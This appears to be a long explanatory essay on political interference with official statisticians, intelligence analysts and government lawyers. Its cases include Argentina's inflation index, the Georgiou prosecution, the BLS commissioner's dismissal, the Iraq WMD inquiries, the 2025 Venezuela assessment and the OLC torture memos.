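In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. By her account, the commerce secretary had demanded the confidential list of shops where her staff collected prices. The official inflation rate then fell well below what shoppers and private economists were seeing.

The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the index against prices that large supermarkets posted online. He found that inflation averaged about 20% a year from 2007 to 2011, compared with about 8% in the official figures. After four years, goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 136 pesos at the official rate and 207 at Cavallo's. The fact that supermarkets sell only part of what people buy can hardly explain so large a gap, especially as Cavallo's method tracked official inflation fairly well in Brazil, Chile and Colombia.

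The false index saved the government money on bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. It also made poverty look lower, since the poverty line depended on the same prices. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began publishing an average of the private figures instead.

In 2013, Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund had censured for inaccurate data. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the official inflation index, and published a rebuilt one in June 2016. By then Argentines had gone more than eight years without a credible official measure of inflation.

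### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece punished a statistician whose figures European authorities accepted. Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund official, took over the country's new statistics agency in 2010, after years of unreliable reports about government borrowing. That November he sent the EU's statistics office revised figures that put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from 13.6%. Part of the increase came from classifying some loss-making public companies as government bodies, as EU accounting rules required.

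People can dispute where the state ends and a public company begins, and the answer mattered to Greece as it negotiated with its creditors. But Greece had agreed to the EU's rules, and Georgiou's job was to apply them. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit and causing €171 billion in damages, according to The Economist's *Significant figure*. The courts repeatedly cleared him of this, most recently in 2019. A European Commission spokeswoman expressed "full confidence" in the agency's data for 2010 to 2015, Courthouse News reported.

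A second charge was that Georgiou had not put the revised figures to a vote of the agency's board. He argued that the European code made him solely responsible for them. A court acquitted him in 2016, but another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. A board can reasonably debate in advance which definition to adopt, but if it votes on the resulting deficit, members can reject a correct figure because they dislike it.

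Georgiou also lost a slander case over his comments on the earlier statistics. The Greek offence of "simple slander" allows a court to hold someone liable for a true statement that damages another person's reputation, as the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains. The UN principles allow agencies to comment on errors, but this gave him little protection in a Greek court.

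The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that his trial over the vote had been unfair, and Greece's Supreme Court annulled the slander judgment that May, according to Amstat News (2023). In September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled his remaining conviction too. His figures had stood throughout, but the fifteen years of legal proceedings would have given a successor reason to hesitate before publishing an unwelcome number.

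### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. The same day, President Donald Trump ordered the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. The Senate had confirmed her in 2024 with votes from both parties, including that of JD Vance, then a senator and later Trump's vice president (Hussein and Olson, 2025, *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support*).

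Large revisions are a fair reason to ask questions, but they happen because BLS publishes its first estimate before many employers have answered its survey, then updates the figure as replies arrive. It could wait and publish a single, more accurate number, but businesses and the central bank would then have to act without recent data. The commissioner doesn't compile the estimate and sees it only after staff have finished it. BLS later revised the disputed July figure by just 1,000, to 72,000, according to Newsday.

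Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Matsumoto promised to have career staff approve any change of method and to announce it in advance with the supporting research.

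There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since the dismissal. BLS reported job losses in several months, and hours before Matsumoto's confirmation it published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. Under Matsumoto, it published a weak November report that also revised the previous two months down by a total of 78,000 jobs. A government that controlled the figures would probably have prevented these results. They are good evidence that the staff kept to their methods, but they can't show whether anyone has become more cautious about research that might annoy the White House.

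The agency has also become weaker for reasons largely unrelated to the dismissal. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and it now collects fewer prices. Because of a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, BLS never published an unemployment rate for that October, the first such gap in its history. These problems make the public's figures less reliable, but they are poor evidence of a plan to hide bad news, because Congress had underfunded the agency for years under both parties.

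Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, welcomed Matsumoto's appointment but worries about a new employment category for federal staff who influence policy. It would remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 people. Groshen fears that the administration will apply it to statisticians, who don't make policy but whose numbers affect it. If that happens, Matsumoto's promise about career staff will offer less assurance, because the government could dismiss them more easily.

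### Two failures and their remedies

The unemployment rate, the poverty line and the price index depend on definitions that people can dispute even when statisticians apply them honestly. Publishing several measures is a good remedy for these disputes, because readers with different values can each find the figure they need. Independence would not settle them, since even a perfectly independent agency would have to decide whether to count discouraged workers in the headline unemployment rate.

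In Argentina, officials overrode an honest method to get the result they wanted. Publishing more measures would not have helped, since six price indexes built on the same false data would all have been wrong. The remedy was to stop ministers from controlling the people who produced the figures. The failure was less complete in Greece and the United States, where governments punished or removed a statistician but the published figures remained in place.

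British governments changed the official count of unemployed benefit claimants about thirty times in the 1980s and 1990s, and most of the changes lowered it. Each new definition was defensible, and officials applied it honestly, but the pattern suggests that ministers liked the results. Publishing the old series next to the new one would have shown the effect of each change. Letting an independent agency choose the definition would have removed the suspicion about ministers' motives.

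These three countries are well known because the interference was blatant or the victim fought back, so they are weak evidence of how often officials quietly pressure statisticians elsewhere. Argentina's false index was also unusually easy to expose, because anyone could compare it with shop prices. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a false deficit, since the government holds most of the accounts.

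## Intelligence analysis: findings of official inquiries

Outsiders can rarely check an intelligence assessment, because most of the evidence behind it is secret. Much of what the public knows about political pressure on analysts therefore comes from official inquiries, which can obtain classified documents and question the people who wrote them. The best-known inquiries followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after American and British agencies had wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons.

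### How close analysts should be to policymakers

Analysts tell policymakers what is happening abroad and what may happen next, and policymakers decide what to do about it. For example, Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes a report on Iran by the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who combine the views of the 18 US intelligence agencies. The council concluded that even a large-scale American attack would be unlikely to topple Iran's government. It was up to the president to decide whether to attack.

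Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analysis, thought this division of labour required analysts to keep some distance from policymakers. He worried that if they worked too closely together, analysts would start to share the policymakers' hopes. He wrote that analysts should stand behind policymakers "with the book opened at the right page" and should analyse alternative courses of action, if asked, "without indicating choice". Kent's analyst resembles Pielke's honest broker, but discusses options only when asked.

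Others thought distance between analysts and policymakers was the greater danger. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, warned that policymakers would not read analysis that ignored their questions. Paul Wolfowitz, a former defence official, complained in 1995 that analysts' claims to special authority could hide ignorance or "policy bias". This was a fair point, since policymakers cannot correct analysts they are not allowed to question. But Wolfowitz was deputy defence secretary in the early 2000s, when a Pentagon office passed raw reports about Iraq to senior officials outside the normal channels. Some of the people who most wanted to question the analysts had already made up their minds about the war.

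### Directive 203 and its probability words

In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies and required it to protect the objectivity of their analysis. Its main rules for analysis are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments require annual training in the standards and strengthen the role of the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicization.

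The directive forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to suit "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". They must describe how good their sources are, including any motive a source might have to mislead. They must separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations, list the evidence that would change their judgment, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

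Analysts must also use standard words for probability. Kent had seen the need for this in 1951, when his office told policymakers that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65%, but a State Department official had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The directive now ties each term to a range:

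| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may not put one of these terms in the same sentence as a confidence level such as "high confidence", because the two measure different things. You can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

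The scale prevents the worst misunderstandings, but some of its ranges are wide. A president who would act only if the probability were above 70% cannot tell from the word "likely" whether to act. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief also calls the scale prone to miscalculation and misunderstanding. Printing the number next to the word would solve much of this problem.

The directive tries to keep policy preferences out of analysis, but it doesn't remove all value judgments. It asks analysts to discuss what events mean for US interests, so they are supposed to be neutral between American politicians but not between countries. It also asks them to pay particular attention to unlikely events with a high impact, which requires deciding which impacts are bad enough to qualify. Analysts also may not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Betz's frank scientist,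 who weakens a claim until it is secure, would often break that rule.

### Kinds of politicization

Politicization can take the form of direct pressure, selective demand or anticipation. Direct pressure means someone in power tells an analyst to change a conclusion. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) gives an example from her career at the CIA. In Baghdad in March 2005, an American general who was about to brief the president sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. She then printed the altered version for him.

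Selective demand is harder to recognise, because policymakers don't dictate any answer. They keep asking about a threat they want to emphasise and never ask what could go wrong with their own plan. Every reply may be honest, but the government ends up with many reports on one side of the question and none on the other.

Anticipation requires no action by policymakers. Analysts guess which conclusion will be welcome and ask for less evidence before accepting it, perhaps without noticing. Retaliation makes this more likely, because analysts who have seen a colleague lose a job over an unwelcome finding have a reason to avoid such findings even if no one tells them to.

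Policymakers can also leave the analysis alone and quote only the parts they like, which Curlee calls cherry-picking. She worked in the White House under Joe Biden and Donald Trump and now severely criticizes Trump's treatment of the agencies. Citing the political scientist Richard Betts, she acknowledges that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization just because they disagree.

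### What the Iraq inquiries found

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Three inquiries examined the mistake. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004. A review for the British government, led by the former civil servant Lord Butler, reported the same month. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a conservative judge, followed in March 2005.

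| Inquiry | What it could examine | Finding on pressure | Finding on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Classified reports and more than 200 interviews; it postponed the question of how officials had used the intelligence | No evidence that officials tried to coerce analysts into changing their weapons judgments | The evidence did not support most of the main judgments, or the estimate overstated it |
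| Robb-Silberman commission | Classified reports, including articles from the president's daily briefing; it had no authority to study how policymakers used them | No evidence that political pressure had influenced the weapons assessments | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments |
| Butler review | British intelligence files and the government's public dossier on Iraq, but not the political decision to go to war | No evidence that officials' policy concerns had pulled the assessments in any direction | Important sources were unreliable, and the dossier put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear |

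All three blamed poor analysis more than political interference. The Senate committee described "group think", in which analysts assumed that Iraq had weapons and read ambiguous evidence accordingly. For example, the CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly judged that they were more likely to be for rockets.

The committee also criticised "layering", which means building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who forgets this may describe a conclusion as nearly certain when the chance is about even.

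The Robb-Silberman commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. They relied heavily on a defector code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. The commission also reported that a CIA analyst who pressed for a reassessment of Curveball in 2003 had to leave his unit after managers accused him of making waves. That pressure came from people inside the agency who were protecting their earlier work.

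Both governments also told the public less about the uncertainty than they had heard from their own experts. The British dossier left out warnings that the classified assessments had given about the limits of the evidence. It also repeated a claim that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that the claim probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons.

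Inductive risk helps to explain these mistakes. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and the Americans had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Butler suspected that analysts were overreacting to these earlier errors. Fear of missing another threat can justify warning the president early, but not inflating the probability. If analysts inflate it, the president may add his own caution to theirs and go to war over an unlikely threat.

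### Why critics thought the inquiries too narrow

Paul Pillar, the National Intelligence Council's senior officer for the Middle East before the war, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries had looked for the wrong thing. They had mostly asked analysts whether anyone had coerced them. This could reveal only the crudest pressure, and few analysts would admit to giving in, since that is more shameful than an honest mistake. Pillar described the pressure as a strong wind blowing in one direction, and said analysts bent to it, perhaps without realising.

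He also complained that officials asked repeatedly about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but by his account nobody in the administration requested a broad assessment of Iraq, including what might follow an invasion, until a year into the war. The Council wrote one on its own initiative. Interviewing analysts about pressure would not have uncovered this problem, because each request for more work on al-Qaeda was legitimate.

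The inquiries gave Pillar some support. Three Democrats on the Senate committee noted that the CIA's own ombudsman had said the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. The Robb-Silberman commission accepted that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. In 2008 the Senate committee finally reported on officials' public statements. It found that the intelligence had supported many of their claims about weapons, though often with more doubt than they conveyed. The intelligence had not supported their suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

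Official inquiries are best at establishing what was in the documents. They can compare drafts to show when a caveat was deleted, and ask the person who deleted it why. They can also show that the evidence was too weak for the conclusion, whatever the analysts' motives. But an inquiry with only the printed slides from Baghdad in 2005 would probably have noticed nothing wrong, because the graph was already missing from them.

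An inquiry also can't determine what analysts would have written without any pressure. The best available comparison is with France and Germany, whose intelligence agencies also believed that Iraq probably had some forbidden weapons, although their governments opposed the war. This suggests that American analysts could have made much the same mistake under a president with no interest in invading. Political pressure better explains why they didn't reconsider in early 2003, when UN inspectors were visiting suspected sites and finding nothing.

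### Scoring forecasts

Inquiries are also a poor guide to how accurate analysts usually are, because they are set up to study estimates that proved wrong. David Mandel and Alan Barnes avoided this problem in a 2014 study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. They compared the probabilities the analysts had given with what happened.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, analysts get better average scores if they can tell likely events from unlikely ones and if their probabilities match how often the events occur.

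The Canadian analysts did well on both counts. More than nine in ten of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that events they rated as likely happened more often than they predicted. They were more underconfident in forecasts that mattered more for policy. Perhaps they were more afraid of being wrong when the stakes were high. If so, concern about consequences affected their probabilities, though in the opposite direction from Iraq.

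These results come from one unit, which Barnes had run, and some of its forecasts were easy. The method also needs many forecasts with clear outcomes, so it could not have tested the 2002 estimate before the invasion. But it could detect anticipation without relying on anyone's honesty. If analysts kept exaggerating the threats their government wanted to hear about, the threats they rated 70% likely would occur much less than 70% of the time.

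### The 2025 Venezuela assessment

Direct pressure rarely leaves written evidence, but it may have in 2025. That January the White House adviser Stephen Miller asked whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The answer mattered because the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president deport citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it.

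Emily Harding's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what followed. In February the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela was probably not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act in March anyway, and the New York Times reported the Council's finding five days later. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence (DNI), then told the Council to "rethink" the assessment and produce one that reflected "basic common sense". In April he reportedly wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

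The revised memo softened some language but kept the original judgment, according to Just Security. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) cited as evidence that the government had cleared the gang out of its prison base in 2023, though low-level officials may have helped its leaders escape. The FBI partly dissented. Based on interviews with detained migrants, it thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members reach the United States. Most other agencies did not believe the migrants, who had reasons to say what their interviewers wanted to hear. The memo reported both views, as Directive 203 requires. A later FBI report also contradicted the Council, according to the Miami Herald.

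The request may have been innocent. New interviews had come in since February, and policymakers often ask analysts to revisit old judgments. Harding considers this possible, and ODNI called the New York Times's account of the emails "false and fabricated". But if the April email is genuine, it gives a political reason for rewriting the memo, and new evidence would not explain that reason.

In May 2025, days after ODNI released the memo, Gabbard fired the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office told PBS News that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples, and said Gabbard was ending the "politicization" of intelligence. The Independent's *Gabbard fires top officials for alleged leaking* reported a different accusation, that they had leaked to the media. It also reported a staff member's denial that the memo's conclusion had played any part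 in the firings. Leaking classified material would be a good reason to fire someone, but the office offered the public no evidence of it. The timing and the emails make retaliation more plausible.

The Council shrank further after Gabbard left in June 2026 and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience. About 20 of the Council's staff left or lost their posts, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Pulte also put on leave the deputy director who effectively led the Council. Under the directive, the ombuds reports to whoever holds that post. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the intelligence committee, denied that these were mass firings and said most of those leaving were career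 officers returning to their home agencies. He had wanted a smaller office for years, as had some former intelligence officials with no loyalty to Trump, so the cuts are weaker evidence of retaliation than the 2025 firings.

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator, as permanent director in July. By October he was trying to return the office to its traditional work, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that in November he began asking some of the removed staff to come back.

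Curlee wants Congress to require written notice when a director removes the Council's chair and to have the ombuds report directly to the congressional oversight committees. She doubts any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, but both changes would give a later inquiry a record to examine.

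## Government legal advisors and the torture memos

A mistaken legal opinion can lead a president into a bad decision, as a mistaken intelligence assessment can, but it can also protect the people who carry the decision out. In the United States, many of the government's legal opinions come from the Office of Legal Counsel, a small part of the Justice Department that tells the president and government agencies what the law allows. Its lawyers have to reach a conclusion because the government needs to know whether it may act, whereas a budget office can describe the options and leave the question open.

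### Why the office's opinions carry so much weight

In 1793 George Washington's government asked the Supreme Court for advice about US treaty obligations during a war between Britain and France. The Court refused, partly because the Constitution already lets the president ask the heads of departments for opinions. *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (2004), by Walter Dellinger, Dawn Johnsen and 17 other former lawyers from the office, traces the office's role to that refusal.

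The office's opinions bind the whole executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. A court can disagree only if someone brings a case, which is unlikely when the programme is secret or involves military force abroad. Prosecutors would also struggle to convict an official who had relied on the Justice Department's written assurance. Jack Goldsmith, who led the office in 2003 and 2004, described this as the power to hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards".

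### Advocates and advisors

A lawyer in court may offer any reasonable argument for a client, because an opposing lawyer will attack it and a judge will decide. The Justice Department does this when it defends an act of Congress, even if its lawyers think the other side has the better argument. But when the department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the government, it is supposed to give the most accurate reading of the law, even if that reading blocks something the president wants. This is called the best-view standard.

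Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the law permits a plan. As an advocate, the lawyer could properly argue that the plan is lawful, but as an advisor, the lawyer would have to say that it probably isn't. An official who mistakes the advocate's argument for advice will be badly misled about whether the plan is lawful.

The difference matters most when nobody argues the other side. When only one side appears before a judge, professional rules require its lawyer to reveal important facts that hurt the client's case. *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the Justice Department's ethics investigators, the Office of Professional Responsibility, applied similar reasoning to secret legal advice. The former officials also said that "lawful" must not come to mean "unlikely to lose in court", since a president whose actions no court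 will review could then do almost anything.

### How the 2002 memo defined torture

In April 2002 the CIA asked the office how far the federal torture statute limited its interrogators. The CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members, though it later concluded that he had not belonged to al-Qaeda. The statute makes it a crime for an official outside the United States to act with the specific intent to cause a prisoner severe physical or mental pain or suffering.

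The office replied on 1 August with two memos signed by its head, Jay Bybee. His deputy, John Yoo, did much of the drafting. The first, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), interpreted the statute. The second, which was classified, approved specific techniques, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning.

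The statute doesn't define "severe". Yoo and Bybee first consulted dictionaries, which describe severe pain as hard to endure. They then looked at laws on health benefits that use the same phrase to define a medical emergency. Under those laws, patients have an emergency if their symptoms, "including severe pain", would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious danger to their health, or serious harm to an organ or bodily function, without immediate care. Yoo and Bybee concluded that physical pain is torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

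This conclusion doesn't follow, because the health laws treat severe pain as a warning sign and don't specify how much pain counts as severe. Someone with severe chest pain may turn out to have indigestion, and some organs fail with little pain. Yoo and Bybee admitted that the laws concerned "a substantially different subject" but used them anyway. Patrick Philbin, another deputy, told Yoo that he disliked the comparison, partly because no identifiable level of pain comes before organ failure.

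### What the memo left out

Yoo and Bybee also argued that an interrogator who did commit torture might avoid conviction by pleading necessity, that is, by claiming he broke the law to prevent a greater harm. They cited a 1980 Supreme Court decision to show that federal courts recognise this defence. They did not mention that in a 2001 case about medical cannabis, the Court had said the 1980 decision left the question open. Yoo later told the ethics investigators that he had not known about the 2001 case. Bybee hadn't known about it either, but thought there was no need to discuss it because it had not quite overruled the 1980 decision.

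The UN Convention Against Torture, which the statute implements, accepts no exceptional circumstances as a justification for torture. Yoo and Bybee argued that Congress had left the necessity defence available by not copying this rule into the statute. They omitted contrary evidence. The Reagan administration had proposed ratifying the treaty with a statement that preserved defences such as self-defence, but George H. W. Bush's administration deleted the statement and told the Senate that no circumstances could justify torture. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility, the memo's drafters knew about Reagan's proposal.

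Another section argued that Congress might have no power to restrict interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief. It did not mention the best-known case on a president defying Congress in wartime, the 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Yoo later replied that the case concerned a domestic labour dispute, not the conduct of a war. The distinction is arguable, but readers of the memo could not assess it because he had left out the case and his reason for setting it aside.

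Yoo and Bybee argued in the memo that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain, but had some other aim, lacked the intention the statute requires. They included some warnings, such as that a jury would probably infer the intention anyway. But the ethics investigators found that the memo's flaws consistently favoured a permissive reading of the statute. Mere carelessness would probably have led to some mistakes in the other direction too.

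### How the memo served the request

The drafting history suggests that Yoo added the memo's sections on possible defences and the president's powers because others wanted them. The Justice Department's Criminal Division had refused to promise in advance that it would not prosecute interrogators. On 15 July 2002 Yoo wrote in an email that he did not intend to discuss either subject. The next day he met lawyers at the White House and then began work on sections about both. When Philbin suggested removing them, Yoo answered, "They want it in there," and Philbin did not ask who "they" were.

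The Office of Professional Responsibility inferred that someone at the meeting had probably requested the sections, perhaps to make up for the missing promise. However, Yoo remembered that he and his colleagues had thought of the sections themselves, and investigators could not recover most of his emails. Bybee argued that there would be nothing wrong with answering a client's question. He was right, but a request for a section on necessity does not explain why the section left out the Supreme Court's latest comment on the subject.

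### Withdrawal and replacement

The first memo guided the government for almost two years without public criticism. Newspapers revealed it in June 2004, which allowed outside lawyers to read it, and Goldsmith withdrew it that month. That December his successor, Daniel Levin, published a replacement in which the Office of Legal Counsel rejected the comparison with organ failure and dropped the sections on presidential power and defences as unnecessary.

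The office's answer to the CIA changed much less than its reasoning. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who then ran the office, signed new classified memos that found the CIA's techniques lawful, separately and in combination. Michael Mukasey, George W. Bush's last attorney general, called the 2002 memo a "slovenly mistake" but considered Bradbury's analysis correct. Better arguments may have supported the same conclusion, or the lawyers, whose memos were secret again, may still have been reluctant to stop a programme already under way. In January 2009 Barack Obama barred officials from relying on any of this advice.

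### The ethics finding and its reversal

In July 2009 the ethics investigators concluded that Yoo had intentionally violated his duty to give independent, thorough and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. They planned to refer both men to the state bodies that discipline lawyers. David Margolis, a senior career official who had reviewed such findings since the 1990s, overruled them in January 2010.

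Margolis (2010), in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, wrote that the investigators had not identified a "known, unambiguous" standard that the two men had broken. He noted that the investigators had ignored their own test for misconduct in their first two drafts and had changed their argument about the health laws. In the second draft, they claimed there was no authority for interpreting a phrase by looking at unrelated statutes. In the final report, they accepted the technique but called its use here unreasonable because the health laws were so different and did not define severe pain.

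Margolis found only "poor judgment", according to JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010), and stressed that he was not endorsing the memos. As Slate explained, the department's test for misconduct requires proof of a guilty state of mind, which ordinary ethics rules do not require. So his decision is weak evidence that the advice was good.

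Defenders of the memos made three arguments. Mukasey and his deputy complained that the investigators had ignored the pressure and lack of time after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yoo's lawyers objected that the investigators relied on standards from 2004 and 2005, after he wrote the memos. This is a fair objection to punishing him under those standards, but the rules for lawyers in Washington already required independent and candid advice. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that the memo was right to cover only law, not morality or policy. However, the omitted cases and treaty history were legal material, so a purely legal analysis should have covered them.

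Margolis suspected that Yoo believed what he wrote. A reader's comment on Opinio Juris' *David Margolis's Whitewashing* (2010), a post critical of Margolis's decision, quotes his fear that Yoo's "loyalty to his own ideology and convictions" had clouded his view of his duty. If so, a rule against pleasing the client would not have helped much because Yoo would have thought he was obeying it. He needed a colleague who disagreed with him and had the power to stop him. Philbin disagreed, but on the night of 1 August, when the White House wanted a signature, he told Bybee he could sign because the sections Philbin disliked did not affect the conclusion.

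### Safeguards for honest advice

Three documents set out how the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) should avoid another such failure: the former officials' principles, Bradbury's *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), and *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), which David Barron, then acting head, wrote to replace Bradbury's.

| Safeguard | Former officials, 2004 | Bradbury, 2005 | Barron, 2010 |
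|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best view of the law; rejects advocacy | The "correct answer", after weighing reasonable counterarguments | Best understanding of the law; rejects advocacy |
| Publication | Presumed, unless there are strong reasons against it | Selected opinions only; most are confidential | Presumed for significant opinions, with exceptions for secret or privileged material |
| Consultation | Ask all affected agencies, if time permits | Ask agencies for their views, and usually show the requesting agency a draft | Ask agencies for their views, but don't ordinarily circulate drafts outside the office |
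| Written reasons | Address substantial arguments on all sides | Present both sides in a balanced way | Address significant arguments on all sides, and admit when time was short |

All three also describe review by a second deputy, which the office already had in 2002. The most important change was the presumption of publication, because a lawyer who expects critics to read an opinion has a strong reason to address contrary cases. But the exception for classified material covers many of the opinions that no court will see, including those on interrogation and war, and honest advice depends most on publication in those cases.

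Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because agencies might stop asking for advice if the office published every opinion in which it found a plan illegal. The former officials accepted that such an opinion should ordinarily stay confidential if the agency drops the plan.

Circulating drafts involves a similar trade-off. Specialists in other agencies can catch mistakes, but people who want a particular answer can also press for it. In 2002, a draft incorporated comments from the White House counsel and the head of the Criminal Division. Barron's rule gives the requesting agency less opportunity to edit the answer, but it also makes outsiders less likely to notice a missing case.

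### Does the office ever refuse?

Critics complain that the office still approves most of what presidents ask for. Investigators have documented the 2002 memos unusually well, but the memos can't settle this. They prove that a binding opinion can omit contrary authority, pass internal review and remain in force for nearly two years. Like the Iraq inquiries, they do not show how often this happens. Counting published opinions would not give a reliable answer either, because many refusals and some approvals stay confidential, and officials may abandon a plan after a phone call.

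Presidents can also seek the answer they want from other lawyers. In March 2011 Obama ordered air strikes on Libya without authorisation from Congress. Goldsmith recounts in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the “Best View”* that the White House counsel, Bob Bauer, warned Obama in May of a "looming" legal problem. A 1973 law requires presidents to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The office's acting head thought the strikes counted as hostilities, but Obama sided with other lawyers who thought they did not, including Harold Koh, who had called the 2002 memo "blatantly wrong".

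Bauer has since criticised the best-view standard. He doubts that anyone has a fully coherent account of which view is "best", and warns that the label can disguise judgments that are not really about law. The office's own rules partly support him. Bradbury told its lawyers to be faithful to the Constitution's original meaning, while Barron told them to consider its structure, purpose and past interpretations as well. Two honest lawyers could follow these instructions and reach different best views. But letting the office approve any reasonable position would give a determined president much more freedom to act. The best-view standard would at least have required Yoo and Bybee to explain why their reading was better than the obvious alternatives.

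### The opinion on boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military killed 11 people on a boat that it said was carrying drugs for the gang Tren de Aragua. It was the first of many strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. According to *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, Donald Trump had sidelined the Office of Legal Counsel for most of the year and appointed someone to lead it only in August, as preparations for the attacks increased. The Washington Examiner reported that the administration had asked for the office's opinion in July.

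The resulting opinion was classified, so the public learned about it from leaks. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the opinion was meant to shield everyone in the chain of command from prosecution, and that it treated the drugs as lawful military targets because their sale pays for the cartels' operations. Goddard (2025), in *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims*, quotes a New York Times report that the opinion, more than 40 pages long, depends on the premise that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. That premise came largely from the White House's assertions.

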